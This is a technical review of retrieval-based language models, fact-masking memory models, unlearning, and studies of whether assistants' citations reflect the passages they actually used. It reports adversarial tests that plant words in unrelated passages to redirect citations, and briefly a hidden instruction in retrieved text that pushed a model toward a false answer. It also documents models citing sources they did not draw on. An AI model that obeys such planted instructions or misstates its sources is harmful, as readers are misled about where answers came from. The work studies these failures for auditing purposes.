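Unlike the original kNN-LM's network, SILO's never trained on the documents in its memory, so those documents have no hidden influence through the network's own probabilities or the keys. A document in the memory can affect a prediction only through its stored tokens, and anyone with the record can calculate by how much. The permissively licensed text that the network was trained on still affects predictions through the weights, and no list shows its influence.

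### Taking Harry Potter out

Min and colleagues tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel with a memory of about a billion tokens from other books. With the other six novels in the memory, average perplexity was 12.9. Without them it was 16.5, and with no memory at all it was 17.4. Deleting the six novels removed four fifths of the memory's benefit, and unrelated books supplied the rest.

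SILO's guarantee that deleted data can't contribute to any prediction covers only the deleted copy. Other books in the memory may quote the Harry Potter novels, and SILO's permissive training text includes discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, which surely mention Harry Potter occasionally. An owner who wants every trace removed would have to search both the memory and the training text for quotations.

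The paper's examples of attribution come from the same novels. In one, the word to predict is "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, in a passage from the sixth book about a mass breakout. The closest neighbour is a passage from the fourth book in which a character recalls who had him sent to Azkaban. That passage influenced the prediction but is not evidence that a breakout happened. As with the mushroom example for kNN-LM, a reader can tell whose text the system used but not whether the sentence is true. Knowing whose text was used may be enough for copyright, and Min and colleagues suggest that developers could pay owners whenever their text contributes to a prediction.

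Searching its memory makes SILO considerably slower than an ordinary model, and it can still copy protected text from that memory word for word. Min and colleagues say that developers may still need permission to store a text, and that relying on old books could make a model more prejudiced.

### Masking the facts in a document

SILO sorts text by licence, so its weights can memorise facts from any permissively licensed document. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the facts in a document from the language around them.

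An earlier version of their paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), explains the division with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. A model can use the general knowledge that a person has a mother and is born at some time and place in many other sentences. The date, the town and his mother's name are useful only in text about Napoleon, so the model should look them up.

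Preparing the training text takes several steps. GPT-4o first marks the facts in 1,000 documents. A second model helps to filter out the worst annotations, and a third learns from the remainder how to mark the whole collection, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value. The database holds 54.6 million of them. The annotation model also inserts a lookup into the text just before the fact:

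Napoleon was born on [(Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The network then trains on this text with the usual loss, apart from one change:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The number mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value (the date inside the brackets) and 1 for almost all others. Training therefore rewards the network for writing the query and for writing the date after the brackets, which it can copy from the returned value, but never for predicting the date before the lookup.

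When generating text, the model writes a query such as "Napoleon, Birth Date" wherever it predicts that a fact is needed. The program then pauses generation, finds the database entry with the most similar wording, inserts its value and resumes generation.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether masking worked by training on invented facts and tracking how well the network predicted the returned values. The loss on these values fell quickly with ordinary training, because the network was memorising them, but stayed high with masking. They also varied the share of facts moved to the database, starting with those that an ordinary model found hardest to learn. Perplexity and the accuracy of generated biographies both kept improving as more facts were moved, up to the point where all of them were in the database.

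### How Co-LMLM looks up a fact

Many facts do not fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same group at Cornell, lets a value be any phrase copied word for word from a document, such as "an avant garde artist of post-war Poland". Each entry also records its source document, so a reader can check the context.

Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents, and two smaller models were trained on those annotations to mark the rest. The larger training collection was 90 billion tokens of educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu dataset, with some Wikipedia text near the end of training. For every marked phrase, the annotation models also wrote a question that the phrase answers, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?"

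Co-LMLM doesn't write its queries in words. When it needs a fact, it emits a single lookup token, and the program uses the network's vector at that point as the query. Training has to make this vector useful for searching. It does so by moving the vector f at each lookup token towards the vector q that the same network computes for the matching question, and away from the vectors of other questions. The loss for each pair includes the term

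− log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f · qₖ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch of training text. The constant τ is 0.07, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences: a question whose dot product with f is 0.1 higher gets a share about four times as large. As in the earlier design, the main training loss leaves out the values returned by lookups.

After training, the program runs the model over the collection once more. At every lookup token it stores the network's vector as a key and the marked phrase as the value. The Wikipedia memory has about 240 million entries, and adding the web pages raises this to 2.2 billion.

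When someone uses the model, each lookup token triggers a search for the closest key, and the program inserts the phrase stored with that key. Asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*, Co-LMLM fetched "Lisa Unger" before writing anything, then named her as the author. If no key is similar enough, the search returns nothing and the model relies on its weights instead.

### With lookup switched off

Feldman and colleagues tested how much factual knowledge remains in Co-LMLM's weights by preventing the model from emitting the lookup token. The table compares their model with 360 million weights, trained on FineWeb-Edu, with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. All scores are percentages. Most of the tests are short questions, but in T-REx the model must complete a statement, and FactScore is the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports.

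| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general quiz questions) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The fall from the third column to the last shows that Co-LMLM's answers depend on its memory. Comparing the last column with the ordinary model shows whether facts were also kept out of the weights. With retrieval off, RETRO matched an ordinary model at predicting text, which suggested that its weights had learned just as much. Co-LMLM with lookup off answers only half as many quiz questions as the ordinary model and completes a third fewer statements, so masking has evidently kept some facts out of its weights.

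Some facts remain in the weights. The model scores 9.2 on TriviaQA, half the score of an ordinary network of the same size, and about two thirds of the ordinary network's score on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues, whose earlier model showed a similar pattern, acknowledge that "some knowledge still remains unremoved".

Some of this is deliberate. The instructions for marking facts exclude anything an educated adult would know, such as that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Co-LMLM would therefore probably still answer a question about boiling water from its weights, as the assistant that displayed a cookery book did. The annotation models also miss some facts they should mark, 19 of 723 in a check of 25 Wikipedia articles. That is a low rate, but a well-known fact appears in thousands of documents, and the network can learn it from the copies they miss.

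The other three scores are harder to interpret. On SimpleQA, the ordinary model gets almost no answers right, so masking had little knowledge to keep out of the weights. On PopQA, Co-LMLM without lookup does almost as well as the ordinary model, but both may be guessing from clues such as a town's name, which often suggests its country. On FactScore, Co-LMLM without lookup does better than the ordinary model, possibly because it writes vaguer biographies. FactScore measures only the share of claims that are true, so a biography with little information can still score well.

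Blocking the lookup token also puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training, so some of its errors may come from this disruption and not from a lack of knowledge. The weights could therefore hold more knowledge than the last column suggests, and someone trying to extract it, for example by training the model further, might recover more.

Keeping facts out of the weights did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities. On five tests of language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%. Co-LMLM's SimpleQA score is about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But pasting four Wikipedia passages in front of each question raised the ordinary model to 42.5% on TriviaQA and 86.4% on T-REx, well above Co-LMLM on its own. For a developer who cares only about accuracy, ordinary retrieval may be the better choice on questions like these, but Co-LMLM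 gives more control over where facts are stored.

### Deleting a fact

If a fact exists only in the memory, deleting it there should make the model forget it. Researchers call this "unlearning", and it is difficult with ordinary models because further training to suppress one fact tends to damage others. Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors, whom a model can't have learned about anywhere else.

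The task is to forget 5% of this material, or ten authors, without losing the rest. Zhao and colleagues first trained a limited memory model on all the authors, with the facts masked and stored in the database. They then deleted the entries for the ten authors without changing the weights. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the result and a model that had never trained on those ten (p > 0.05). The model still knew the other authors and did as well as before on general questions. NPO, one of the best methods that work by further training, made the model worse in both areas.

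Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM and got the same result. This is good evidence that masking works on facts that appear only in annotated text. However, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test detected no difference. Invented authors are also an easy case, whereas a real person's details may appear in hundreds of documents. The operator would have to find all the resulting entries, and the network may have learned some of the details from sentences that the annotation models missed.

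### Editing without forgetting

Changing a fact is easier than deleting it, because a change can work even if the weights still store the old fact. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) took finished Qwen3 models, which had already memorised many facts, and trained them further to look facts up in an existing database. The main database was YAGO, which contains about 109 million facts. KARLA writes each query as a relation from a fixed list followed by a subject, such as "total population" and then "Paris". The program marks the answer in the text, so a reader can tell which words came from the database.

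To test editing, they replaced all the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population, area and other properties. This large-scale value substitution is a harder test than updating Atlas's memory from 2017 to 2020, because the Atlas experiment used facts that were barely stored in the weights. Without further training, a KARLA model with four billion weights gave the new answer to 96.1% of 1,072 questions.

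When the same Qwen model, without KARLA's training, was given the new facts in its prompt, it followed them 87.3% of the time overall. The rate was 89.1% for the least famous quarter of the entities but only 77.8% for the most famous quarter, while KARLA stayed above 95% for both. Crespin and colleagues note that a different prompt might improve the overall figure, but they doubt that it would remove the weakness on famous entities. A model therefore seems to follow edits more reliably when it is trained to look facts up than when it is given them in its prompt.

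However, KARLA's weights retain the facts learned by Qwen, the original model. When every lookup came back empty, the four-billion-weight KARLA model answered 24.7% of PopQA questions, slightly more than Qwen's 23.4%. Crespin and colleagues also trained KARLA to fall back on its weights after a failed lookup. If an operator deleted the population of Paris from the database, KARLA would probably answer with the figure that Qwen had memorised. An auditor could see from the failed lookup in the log that the answer came from the weights, but the deletion would not have removed the figure from them.

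Operators can therefore use a system like KARLA to correct a fact, but to erase one they need a model whose weights never stored it.

### Wrong lookups and unreadable queries

Feldman and colleagues examined Co-LMLM's mistakes on 100 PopQA questions. Of its 45 wrong answers, 32 came from lookups that returned the wrong result and 12 from a failure to look up the right detail. In the remaining case, the model retrieved the right answer but didn't give it. Co-LMLM nearly always uses a fact once it has retrieved it, so the retrieved phrases are a good guide to why it gave a particular answer.

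The retrieved entries reveal little about why the search returned them. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then wrote about a photographic magazine published in Québec. A reader can see that the search went wrong and may guess that it matched on the word "photo". But because the query was a list of numbers, the reader can't tell whether the model encoded the question badly or the search matched a good query to a bad entry.

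The earlier design makes this easier to diagnose. If the model had written "The Photo, Director" and received a cinematographer's name, the error would be in the matching or the database, but if it had written "photography magazine, founder", the error would be in the query. A readable query records what the model was looking up, though it doesn't explain how one network generated the query or how another measured its similarity to each entry.

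To measure how this readability affects performance, Feldman and colleagues trained a version of Co-LMLM that writes its queries as plain questions. It scored 15.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9% for Co-LMLM, and 7.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 21.7%. It also took about 13 times as long to form each query. One likely reason for the lower scores is that a vector can carry information from everything the model has written so far, unlike a short written query. Feldman and colleagues give the same reason for Co-LMLM's lead over the earlier design.

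Readable queries can be more accurate than this. On test passages based on YAGO, KARLA's four-billion-weight model chose both the right subject and relation 91% of the time, and it answered 81% of PopQA questions correctly. It had several advantages over Co-LMLM, including a larger network, a curated database and questions in which Crespin and colleagues had replaced ambiguous names. Still, the result suggests that a clean database with a fixed list of relations recovers much of the accuracy lost by using plain-text queries.

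An auditor might be able to interpret a puzzling Co-LMLM query by comparing it with a long list of written questions and reading the closest ones, because training places each query vector near the vector of a matching question. These questions would only approximate the query's meaning, and Feldman and colleagues don't report trying this method.

In the 12 missed lookups, Co-LMLM never searched for the fact it was asked for. When asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, for example, it looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer in the full PopQA test corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. The record has no entry for facts the model didn't look up, so an auditor can treat any name or date without an entry as a product of the weights, which is a useful warning sign.

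### Beyond names and dates

All of these models are small. SILO has 1.3 billion weights, and the largest limited memory model has 382 million. Larger networks memorise more from fewer examples, so occasional annotation errors might do more damage in them. Most of the evidence for limited memory models concerns the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Turning such a model into an assistant requires further training, which changes the network's vectors. The keys stored in Co-LMLM's memory may then no longer match its queries, a problem Feldman and colleagues leave to future work.

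Researchers are trying other ways to make models rely less on their weights. Cohen (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in the training text with anonymous labels, so the network had little chance to connect facts with particular people and places. These models recalled far fewer facts unaided than standard models, but did up to 20–25% better, in relative terms, when answering from imperfect evidence. *Search From the Start* (2026) teaches a model during its initial training to search for knowledge it lacks and to base its text on the passages it finds.

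None of these methods accounts for what a model learns besides facts. A limited memory model trains on every word of a document except the values the database returns, and from those words it learns how to reason, what to emphasise and what tone to take. For example, many biographies in the training text might describe women mainly through their husbands. The database would list the names and wedding dates, and an operator could delete them all. The model might still begin a biography of a woman scientist with her marriage, and no entry would show where it learned to do that. Even choosing the relation in a KARLA query depends on such learning, which is why Crespin and colleagues call retrieval and the knowledge in the weights "entangled rather than substitutable".

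SILO does better here, at least for the documents in its memory. Its weights were never trained on them, so deleting a novel removes the novelist's style along with the plot. But this works only for text that the developer kept out of training, and a model has to learn language and reasoning from some text. SILO learned them mostly from code and court decisions, and the influence of that text on its predictions is as hard to trace as in any other model.

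## Assistants that cite retrieved passages: is the cited source the one used?

Limited memory models are still small research systems. The assistants that most people use combine an ordinary model, whose weights hold many facts, with a search of the web or an organisation's documents. The program puts the retrieved passages in the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. This external memory is not a collection of the model's training examples, but it often covers the same facts as the weights.

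That overlap makes these assistants a hard test of the claim that retrieval makes predictions more transparent and auditable. A citation names one passage as the source, so it seems to settle where the answer came from.

### How a model writes a citation

Khan and Bhuyan used a typical prompt in their study of unfaithful citations. They gave the model a question and five numbered passages, and told it to answer only from the passages, end every sentence with the number of exactly one passage, and reply "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer.

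The model generates the passage number by predicting tokens, as it does the rest of the answer, and nothing in the program checks that citation against what the network did with the passages. In kNN-LM, by contrast, the list of neighbours comes from the calculation that produced the prediction.

Some systems choose citations only after the answer is written, so the citations are always post-rationalised. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that write the answer without any documents and then search for pages that support it. Other systems show the model documents while it writes, but take the citations from a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested a model that cites while it writes, because such a model can cite faithfully.

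### Planting words in the wrong passage

The researchers chose Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of its five documents. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put the article in the prompt and asked again. The model now cited the Nixon article as well.

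Wallat and colleagues repeated this with hundreds of questions from Natural Questions. They kept only the runs in which the original statement reappeared, about two thirds of the total. In these runs, the model cited the planted document 12% of the time when it was unrelated to the question. The rate was 57% for documents the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for another statement.

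The paper says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this is too strong because the 57% is the share of planted documents that attracted a citation. Command R+ cites three documents per statement on average, so it may often have cited the wrong document in addition to the right ones, as it did for *Rocky*. The results are also noisy. Given only the documents it had originally cited, the model repeated the original statement in just about 30–40% of cases. Given only the planted document, it did so in 14–21%.

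Khan and Bhuyan made the test stricter with a prompt that allows only one citation per sentence, so a model that cites the planted passage has to drop its original citation. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. For each sentence of an answer, a program took the four consecutive words with the most letters and copied them into a passage that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited for that sentence.

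One question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about Ledger that describes the role. Another retrieved passage summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the program added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the cartoon summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

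A model might also cite a passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the result of a control without planting:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

In the main test, the control rate is zero because the prompt without the four planted words is identical to the original, and a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control had to be measured when the inserted passage came from a different question. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage in only 0.2% of cases.

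The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Counting every citation of such a passage gives a planted rate of 79–90%, but the control rate is 100% because the researchers had selected these passages for being cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

### Training that rewards correct answers

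Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs. The reward was mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the share of sentences for which the citation moved to the planted passage in the main test:

| Questions | Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
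|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper's summary figure of one citation in seven fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but pooling all three gives about one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan can't explain why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers as well as different sources, but the difference shows that a model's rate can change with the dataset.

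None of the agents improved on the original model by a statistically significant amount. The only significant difference was an increase of three percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study was probably large enough to detect a change of seven points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because an agent that cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward if its answer is right. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words.

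To compare citations fairly, the researchers switched off the agents' usual searches and gave every model the same five passages. Search-R1 then declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two sets of answers may not be comparable. Reinforcement learning might still affect citations when an agent can search for itself.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their main result. The words the program planted are in the passage, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this reading fits. The Heath Ledger case also doesn't show that the answer came from the weights, because the model may have read it in the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. The test does show that a few matching words can determine a citation. It measures how often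 planted words attract a citation, which may differ from how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

### What triggers a citation

Research on a model's internal workings suggests why matching words have this effect. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They copied internal vectors from one run into the other, as in the causal analysis of Atlas, and measured how this changed the likelihood of an opening bracket, which begins a citation, relative to a full stop.

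An early layer changed the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this information to the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, replacing the vectors at that one word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The vectors for the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that most affected the citation. The decision to cite therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the passage and the question mention the same thing, and the model may make that decision in parallel with producing the answer.

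When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant parts of the network by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted, and its answers barely changed. This is further evidence that citing and answering are partly separate. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how much the two processes overlap. They also mapped how the model cites in only one model, with one short document at a time.

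Their account fits the planting results. The cartoon summary and the question about *The Dark Knight* both mention Batman and the Joker. In both planting studies, documents on the question's topic also received more planted citations than unrelated documents.

### Changing a fact in every passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used value substitution to test whether models that cite passages take their answers from them. Each model answered 800 questions from the ASQA dataset, with five Wikipedia passages per question. A program looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and ran the model again. The researchers counted the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false number, and from the model's weights if it contained the original.

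When the program changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, a Qwen model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages. But when it changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, again with citations.

The table shows results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1. The last two columns give the share of claims with at least one citation.

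| Model (billions of weights) | Claims from the weights | Cited, if from the weights | Cited, if from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models added citations to claims from their weights about as often as to claims from the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a citation about where the claim came from. The two smallest models often ignored the instruction to cite. In the Qwen family, the share of claims from the weights rose with model size, although the evidence for this comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. Llama's share was about twice that of the similar-sized Qwen model, so model family matters at least as much as size.

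Larger models probably rely on their weights more often because they know more. Abbas and colleagues found a similar pattern within the seven-billion-weight Qwen model. Of the claims it could also produce without any passages, 13.2% came from its weights, compared with 2.9% of its other claims.

### How false the new value is

The rates depend strongly on how far the program moves a date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 (7) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
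|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a nineteenth-century date for a modern film is behaving sensibly, and it might have relied on the passage if the date had been right. Abbas and colleagues therefore say they measure resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the closest to a test of where a claim came from, and with that change the rates are a little more than half those in the main table.

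In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false number from the passages, added the number it had learned in training and said that the source looked wrong. The test was not designed with such answers in mind. Llama gave them in 0.9% of cases and the smaller Qwen models almost never did. For example, after the program changed the end date of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the largest Qwen model repeated the date with citations and noted that it "could be an error in the provided information".

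Such an answer is more transparent than a bare citation because it tells the reader that the passage and the weights conflict. Abbas and colleagues count it as coming from the passages, since it states the altered value. Excluding these answers would raise the largest Qwen model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people judged 120 of that model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and they tended to attribute such answers to the weights. Their majority verdict agreed with the automatic labels 83% of the time.

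An earlier version of the test gave rates that were too high because the program changed the passages but not their titles, an easy mistake to make when editing a memory. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the researchers counted its answer as coming from the weights. After they changed the titles too and excluded numbers that also appeared in the question, the rate for the seven-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

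The results cover only claims with a number that also appears in the passages, and only models with up to 14 billion weights. The researchers discarded between 19% and 24% of cases because the second answer contained neither number. The trend in the Qwen family suggests that the much larger models in commercial assistants might rely on their weights more, but the trend may not continue at that size. Larger models may also be more likely to point out a conflict, as the largest Qwen model was.

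### Why the rates should not be combined

Both studies tested the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Khan and Bhuyan report 14.0% on Natural Questions, and Abbas and colleagues report 8.2% on ASQA. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, as would adding them to conclude that 22% of citations are unfaithful.

The planting test checks whether the citation changes while the facts in the passages stay the same, whereas the substitution test changes the facts and checks whether the answer changes too. A model that reads about Heath Ledger in one passage and cites another fails the planting test, but it would pass the substitution test if its answer changed when the article did. A model that answers from memory when asked the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, but always cites the article about the film, would pass the planting test and fail the substitution test.

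The percentages also have different denominators. Khan and Bhuyan's are shares of all sentences that followed their citation format, while Abbas and colleagues' are shares of claims with a replaceable number, whether or not the model cited anything. Both tests also create situations that would rarely arise in use, one by planting words and the other by supplying passages that contradict well-known facts.

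### Automatic checks of support

Developers usually check citations with an entailment model, a network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A citation passes if the cited passage implies the statement. In ordinary use, this check can't detect post-rationalisation, where a model produces a statement without using the passage and then cites it. A cookery book cited for the boiling point of water would rightly pass because it supports the statement, even if the model hadn't used it.

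Abbas and colleagues tested whether entailment scores could show if a claim came from the model's weights or from the retrieved passages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from the weights is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The average across four entailment models and six language models was 0.53. Checking only the cited passage, instead of the best match among all five, did not help.

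Abbas and colleagues blame the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from its weights picks a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument is sound for ordinary use, but it can't fully explain this result, because the program had removed the true number from every passage, so the claims from the weights contradicted the passages they cited. An accurate checker should have given these claims lower scores than the claims that matched their passages, but one of the entailment models gave them a higher average score. These checkers can therefore also miss a wrong date in a passage on the right topic.

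### Removing passages and running the model again

Another approach is to measure each passage's influence directly, without using the model's citations. The simplest version, leave-one-out comparison, requires a separate run of the model for each sentence, and a long prompt may contain hundreds of sentences.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the influences from fewer runs. Their method removes a random half or so of the sentences, calculates the probability p that the model would still write the same statement, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

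log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the fitted number wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score a text of 98 sentences.

In tests on two small models, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of a statement at least as much as removing those picked by attention, similarity of meaning or the other methods tested. When the researchers hid an instruction in a retrieved text to make the model give a false answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. A citation would be unlikely to reveal the instruction, since it does not support the answer. Such scores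 can also help a reader find a sentence that the model has misread.

Redundant passages, which can hide a model's dependence from leave-one-out tests, also cause trouble for ContextCite. Suppose two passages give the same opening date for a museum, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.95 with either or both of them but 0.10 with neither. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. ContextCite does better because some of its random selections leave out both:

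log (0.95 / 0.05) − log (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14

Each passage makes this difference only when the other is missing, which happens in half of the selections, so each scores about 2.6. With five such passages, the other four are all missing in only one in 16 selections, so each score falls to about 0.3, and the fitting procedure may round it down to zero.

*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) handles duplicate passages by grouping those with the same content and removing each group as a whole. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) instead uses Shapley values, which average over many combinations. It argues that removing one sentence at a time is faster but less robust, because real systems don't reliably filter out duplicates. Other work aims to reduce computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of one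 source at a time, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a single scoring function for each model, which avoids fitting a new formula for every answer. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) fits no formula and compares the model's probabilities with and without a sentence.

Facts that the model learned in training are a harder problem, because grouping passages doesn't help. If the answer stays just as probable with every passage removed, all the scores will be close to zero. That is correct by the definition of influence, but the model may still have used the passages when they were present.

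Abbas and colleagues' results show how often a deletion test can miss the influence of retrieved passages. Without any passages, the seven-billion-weight Qwen model could still produce the number in 220 of its claims, so a deletion test would have found little influence in these cases. Yet when the program changed the number in the passages, the model adopted the false number in 191 of the 220, or 87%. This is also why deletion tests were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite, which they tried on only this model, scored 0.51. ContextCite's designers did not build it for this purpose, so its low score doesn't contradict their own results.

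### Signs of memory inside the model

Value substitution requires the assistant to generate a second answer from an altered prompt, which it can't easily do for every claim. Researchers have therefore looked in the model's own calculations for signs that it used a passage. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, the best ones compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages, at the disputed number only. Their average AUROC was 0.79. But this signal mostly detects whether the model already knows the number. Among claims that the seven-billion-weight Qwen model already knew, the AUROC was only 0.65.

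An assistant could use such a score to warn readers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many warnings are right. If a missed claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, warnings help when

share of warnings that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, warnings are worthwhile only when more than half of them are right, and the best result for any model was 45%. A developer who considered a missed claim five times as bad as a false warning could reduce the total harm from both errors by 46% for the largest Qwen model, but only by flagging 35% of its claims.

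Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal vectors with and without a document and used the difference to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data. They tested nine models on Wikipedia text from before spring 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and from after January 2018. The predictions had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based only on the probability of the text scored 0.60 at most.

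A model trained on a document can answer from memory, but it may still read the answer from the copy in its prompt. Yu and colleagues say their method cannot certify which source a particular answer used. The old and new articles may also differ in ways unrelated to training. The result held up when the researchers matched the articles by topic, but it fell to chance on another benchmark, which they attribute to how its texts were chosen.

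### What the citations are still good for

These studies set out to find failures, but they also found evidence that answers usually depend on the retrieved passages. In Abbas and colleagues' main test, between 84% and 99% of the claims they could classify followed the passages, even though the passages were false and often contradicted correct information the models already had. In Khan and Bhuyan's main test, between 81% and 97% of citations did not move when the program planted words elsewhere. This is much better evidence of dependence than RETRO's coloured overlaps, and it suggests that correcting a passage will usually correct the answer, provided the operator finds every copy of the error.

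To check whether a statement is true, a reader needs support from a reliable source, and a citation can provide that equally well whether or not the model used the source. For example, a reader can check the boiling point of water in the cookery book, whatever led the assistant to cite it. A source that the model did use can still be wrong. The false iPhone date came from the passages, and a citation to them correctly identified where the model had found it.

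Whether a cited passage influenced an answer matters when someone needs to know why the assistant gave that answer, or whether editing the external memory will change it. It also matters when readers take agreement between an answer and its source as confirmation, or trust an answer more because it has a citation. Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should cite "model memory", or nothing, when an answer comes from its weights. This label would help an auditor, but the model would have to predict it like any other citation, and developers would need a reliable way to check it.

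## Tracing outputs to training data without retrieval

If an assistant labeled an answer "model memory", as Wallat and colleagues propose, the reader would know that the answer came from the weights, but not which training texts the model learned it from. Several methods try to find those texts after an ordinary language model has written its output. If they work well, designers don't need an external memory to make predictions traceable. The methods could also help find influences that came through the weights in systems that do have an external memory.

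### Estimating influence

Retraining a model without a given example would measure that example's influence directly, but repeating this for each of the millions or billions of documents used to train a large model is infeasible. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate this influence from a single trained model.

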